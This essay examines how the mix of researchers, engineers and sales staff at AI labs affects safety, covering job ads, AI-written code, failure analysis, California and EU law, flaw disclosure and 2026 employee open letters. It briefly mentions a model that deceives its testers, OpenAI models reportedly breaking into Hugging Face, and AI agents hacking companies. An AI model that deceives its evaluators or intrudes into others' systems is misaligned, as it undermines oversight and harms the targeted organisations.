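Because researchers and engineers share titles at Anthropic and OpenAI, outsiders have to look elsewhere for clues to the balance between them, such as in job advertisements. The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, apparently from around the start of 2026, uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to sort 708 jobs that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising.

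Research made up 36 percent of Google DeepMind's openings, while sales and related work made up 6 percent. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, sales and related work made up about 40 percent. OpenAI had ten named research teams but only seven openings for research and 31 for engineers who build products. Anthropic had the most openings in safety.

Vacancies are not staff, however. Suppose a lab employs 1,000 people, of whom 300 are researchers and 100 work in sales. It advertises 100 new jobs, 10 in research and 40 in sales, and fills them all:

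research share = 310 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 28 percent

sales share = 140 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 13 percent

Sales had 40 percent of the vacancies but ended up with 13 percent of the staff, and the research share barely moved from 30 percent. A department may also advertise a lot because people keep leaving it. The newsletter's author notes that advertisements miss internal transfers, hires made by acquiring companies, and jobs that labs fill privately. Labs probably recruit many of their best-known researchers privately.

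The categories also make the figures hard to compare. "Sales" included forward deployed engineers, who build and install systems at a customer's premises. OpenAI was advertising for 25 of them and Anthropic for about two, so part of OpenAI's 40 percent figure for sales was engineering. Alignment research counted as research, while other AI safety jobs shared a category with ordinary computer security. Google DeepMind's low figure for sales is also misleading, because the rest of Google sells its models.

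### Whether commercial staff matter more

Even with these problems, the count raises the possibility that the split between commercial and technical staff now matters more than the one between researchers and engineers. A saleswoman who has promised a bank a new model by October has a direct reason to oppose a month's delay, whereas many engineers would welcome it. Forward deployed engineers may feel the same pressure, whatever their training, because they work for a particular customer.

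Commercial staff can also make a lab more cautious. Banks and hospitals are regulated, and the newsletter's author expected Anthropic's research into how models work to help it sell to them. A salesperson whose customers ask for evidence of safety may support the safety team. Sales staff also hear from customers when a product fails.

Job advertisements can't show which effect is larger, because they contain no information about who takes part in release decisions. A company could hire 500 salespeople and give none of them a say in releases. It would be more useful to know whether the head of sales attends the meeting that approves a model, and whether anyone at that meeting earns a bonus for launching on time.

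### Code and research by AI

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. The news site Infobae took this figure from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before selling shares to the public. In the third quarter, daily code contributions per engineer were over 45 times the 2024 level.

AI has been slower to take over research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

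AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two companies' figures are compatible because they measure different things. If an engineer tells a model what to write, rejects two attempts and accepts the third, the model has written all the code for a change that still needed a person.

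This weakens the idea that researchers and engineers notice different hazards, which assumes that they handle the work themselves. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent four hours a day on 100 lines of code, or 2.4 minutes a line. With 45 times as much code and the same four hours, the engineer would have

14,400 seconds ÷ 4,500 lines ≈ 3 seconds a line

Nobody can check code carefully at that speed, so the engineer has to rely on tests and other models. Automated checks can cover every line and may catch more of the hazards people have thought to look for. But engineers also notice problems by accident while fixing something else, and they will notice fewer this way if they no longer fix the code themselves.

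Automation could also make it easier for managers to ignore a worker's refusal. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) records that in June 2018, nine influential software engineers in Google's cloud division refused to work on a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. If a model could have written the feature, Google would have needed them much less. A lab can train its models to report hazards or refuse harmful work, but the managers whose decisions might deserve an objection also control the training.

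A few people could instead gain influence as AI automates more of the work. A lab that relies on 50 specialists to supervise automated research, for example, could find it very hard to lose ten of them. AI has taken over coding faster than research, so engineers who mainly write code may lose influence first. The balance of influence would then shift towards researchers even if the numbers of each stayed the same.

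Anthropic seems to want automation to go much further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as a plan for AI to improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

### Engineers' methods for finding failures

The older cases included several good engineering habits, such as George Graves's weekly review at DuPont of everything that might go wrong. A formal version of this, failure mode and effects analysis, is common in aerospace and nuclear power. A team lists each way a part could fail, then scores the failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it would be, how likely it is, and how hard it would be to detect. The team multiplies the scores to decide what to work on first:

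priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

A short chatbot outage might score 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, because everyone would notice it at once. A model that deceives its testers might score 8 × 3 × 9 = 216, even though the team thinks this is half as likely as an outage.

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies how they might use this method and a newer one. In the newer method, a team maps who or what controls each part of a system and looks for commands that would be unsafe. This can reveal dangers that arise between parts that each work correctly, so it might have helped AT&T foresee the spreading resets of 1990.

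Rismani and colleagues concluded that both methods could usefully structure companies' risk work, but that the industry's fast pace would make them hard to adopt. Only two of the 30 people were engineers, while 11 were researchers and the rest were managers or advisers. They were chosen partly through personal contacts, so the sample doesn't represent the mix in the industry, but it is a reminder that researchers can use engineers' methods too.

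With these methods, a team can also score only the failures it has thought of, and more engineers would not fix that. A new AI model may behave in ways that nobody anticipated. It is hard to say what the equivalent of DuPont's spare fuel channels would be for a model that deceives people.

### Legal duties in California and the European Union

Drug companies in the United States must give the FDA a chance to object before they test a new drug on people, and they need its approval before they sell it. Telephone regulators oversaw Bell's prices, and Bell needed their approval for new lines, but they mostly left equipment design to Bell's engineers. AI developers need no comparable approval to release a model in California or the European Union.

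California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally.

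The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to reduce risks as well as describe them. Companies with the most capable models must test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

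| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the United States | The FDA reviews the trials and approves the drug | The FDA can order new warnings or trials, or withdraw approval |
| Bell's telephone service | Regulators approved new lines and oversaw prices | Regulators could order changes to prices and service |
| AI in California | The developer publishes its own framework and a report on the model | The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation |
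| AI in the European Union | The developer assesses and reduces the risks itself | The Commission can impose fines and have a model withdrawn |

European fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The mix of staff may matter more at an AI developer than at a drug company because outsiders make fewer of the decisions. If the FDA refuses a drug, the company can't sell it, however many of its managers were researchers. Under California's law, the AI developer writes its own framework and decides whether a model is ready, so it matters a good deal who does both. FDA approval doesn't guarantee safety, though, since the agency had approved Vioxx.

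California's law also gives special whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher on a safety team or an engineer who runs the lab's monitoring would probably qualify, but a product engineer who comes across the same danger might have to rely on more general laws. Coverage depends on a person's assignment, as do many of the differences in what people notice.

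The US government has sometimes acted more like a drug regulator, as with the staggered release of GPT-5.6. That same summer, the Trump administration's export controls led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. A drug company knows roughly what evidence the FDA will want years before it applies and can hire people to produce it, but an AI developer can't easily do that when the requirements appear a few weeks before a launch.

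More laws may follow. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, September 2026), the lead legislators behind three state laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot".

### The case for and against publishing

When a lab publishes a dangerous flaw, other developers can look for it in their own models, and customers and governments can judge the risk. Outsiders can also check whether the lab has understood the problem. But publication may inform attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves. Whether the benefits outweigh this harm depends heavily on how quickly developers can repair the flaw.

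A rough measure of the exposure is

attacker-months = attackers who know the flaw × months until developers fix it

If researchers find a trick that makes chatbots give instructions for a cyberattack and keep it secret, ten attackers might discover it anyway and use it for a year before developers notice. If the researchers publish it, 200 attackers might learn it, but developers would start working on a fix at once.

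| What researchers do | Calculation | Attacker-months in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it secret | 10 × 12 | 120 |
| Publish, with a fix in two weeks | 200 × 0.5 | 100 |
| Publish, with a fix in three months | 200 × 3 | 600 |
| Publish, with no fix possible | 200 × 12 | 2,400 |
| Warn developers privately, and publish after a fix in two weeks | 10 × 0.5 | 5 |

With these invented numbers, warning the developer privately and then publishing is by far the best choice. Security researchers often do this, usually with a deadline, because a developer who expects the flaw to stay secret has less reason to hurry. This approach also needs both researchers to find the flaw and engineers to fix it quickly. A lab with many researchers could make things worse if they publish flaws that nobody has time to fix.

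Developers may be unable to fix models that anyone can download, because they can't recall the copies. Supporters of such models reply that outsiders can study and improve them. Willison quotes a 2026 letter that links open models to the long tradition of open-source software, in which people build on one another's work. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and warned in its own statement that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had never called for a ban on downloadable models. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it also has a commercial reason to worry about free alternatives.

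Publishing a method for making models more capable raises a different problem, because there is no flaw to repair. Publication may help other scientists, but it may also help competitors build dangerous systems sooner. Keeping the method secret slows competitors only if they would not soon have found it themselves. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell a safety measure from a commercial one, as with Google's six-month embargo.

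Researchers do not always favour publication. Many protested when Google tried to stop Timnit Gebru and her colleagues from publishing under its name. But in June 2020, about 600 researchers and practitioners asked for the withdrawal of a forthcoming paper that claimed to predict criminality from images, according to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's record of protests. Both groups were trying to prevent harm, which doesn't fit the prediction that researchers will simply push for looser rules.

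Some conferences and journals have begun to review the ethics of AI papers, which takes part of the decision away from employers. In *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, Srikumar (2022) called on them to coordinate their efforts, experiment with different processes and study whether the reviews work. Such reviews can't do much about results that a lab never submits. A rule like trial registration in medicine could help by requiring AI developers to announce their main safety tests before they know the results.

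### What gives AI workers influence

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reviewed six years of protests and campaigns by people working in AI. It attributed their successes mainly to the scarcity of AI workers, which made them hard to replace, and to their strong shared culture, which let them act together. In 2018, for example, 50 researchers said they would boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology over its work with an arms company. The institute soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons.

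Belfield also cites a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company because they thought its products might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. The AI workers may have cared more, or they may have found it easier to get another job.

Two of Belfield's warnings are directly relevant to workforce balance. A company that shifted from research to deploying systems might need less specialised staff, who would be easier to replace. A larger workforce that had not spent years at the same small conferences might also be less united. Both changes are consistent with OpenAI's growth after ChatGPT.

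The best researchers were still scarce in 2025. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that some at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. Data from the venture capital firm SignalFire showed that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. If safety was one of their reasons, these departures put mild pressure on OpenAI, but they also move people worried about safety to a lab that already has many. Google DeepMind reportedly paid some departing researchers not to join a rival for six to 12 months, which makes quitting a weaker threat.

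Nedzhvetskaya and Tan collected 25 collective protests about AI from 2010 to 2020, ten of them against particular contracts. They divided workers into "designers", who build or apply AI, and "trainers", such as people who label data or drive for companies that manage them by algorithm. Designers mostly objected to how a company was using their work, while trainers mostly objected to harm they suffered themselves. Because "designers" includes both researchers and programmers, this division doesn't show whether those two groups differed.

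*No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024), a later study by the same pair, supports the idea that scarce workers get their way more often. It examined 71 incidents in which AI harmed workers. In seven of these, people who were hard to replace, such as doctors and teachers, complained about an algorithm that managed them, and six of the seven ended with a remedy. Seven incidents is a very small sample, and these workers were protecting themselves. Employers may be less willing to give way when workers are trying to protect strangers and the remedy is to delay a product.

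### The open letters of 2024 and 2026

In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation for speaking publicly about serious risks. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Belfield had listed such agreements as one of the main limits on workers' power. California's law now partly solves this problem for the safety staff it covers.

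In early 2026, hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter against some military uses of AI, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the signers feared the government would get its way by making each company think the others would give in. They were right to worry, because both companies later made agreements with the Pentagon.

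The largest letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the automation of AI research. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list of signers that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The copy has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. There were 267 anonymous signers.

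Most signers at Anthropic and OpenAI who gave a title gave "Member of Technical Staff" or something similar, so only Google's signers can be sorted by role with any confidence. Of the 94 named Google signers with a title in the copy, 32 were researchers, 25 were research engineers, 27 were software or other engineers, and 10 did other work. Counting research engineers as engineers, engineers outnumbered researchers 52 to 32, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only researchers worry about where AI is going.

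These numbers don't show which group was more likely to sign, because Google does not publish how many researchers and software engineers could have signed. If there were 1,000 researchers and 10,000 engineers, the rates would be 3.2 percent and about 0.3 percent. With 1,000 of each, they would be 3.2 and 2.7 percent. The rates are also uncertain because about half of Google's signers were anonymous or gave no title.

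Only about nine people across all the companies listed a job in sales, although sales and related work made up 40 percent of the openings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Sales staff may have been less worried, less likely to hear about the letter, or more likely to leave out their titles.

The letter is also a poor test of whether staff can influence their employers, because the employers mostly agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies. The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

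That request would have been much harder to grant. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement that AI might soon need to slow down, but also a belief that slowing down alone would be too damaging for any lab. If managers believe this, even irreplaceable staff may not change their minds by threatening to leave, because giving in also looks ruinous. Staff then have more reason to press the government to restrain every lab at once. Within a week, Rep. Josh Gottheimer had backed the letter and called for mandatory rules, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

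Anthropic's employees may have some formal power as well. According to Mowshowitz's account of the share filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that helps choose the company's directors. They could use this power to defend a cautious decision or to remove a check on a reckless one, much as OpenAI's staff helped defeat their board in 2023.
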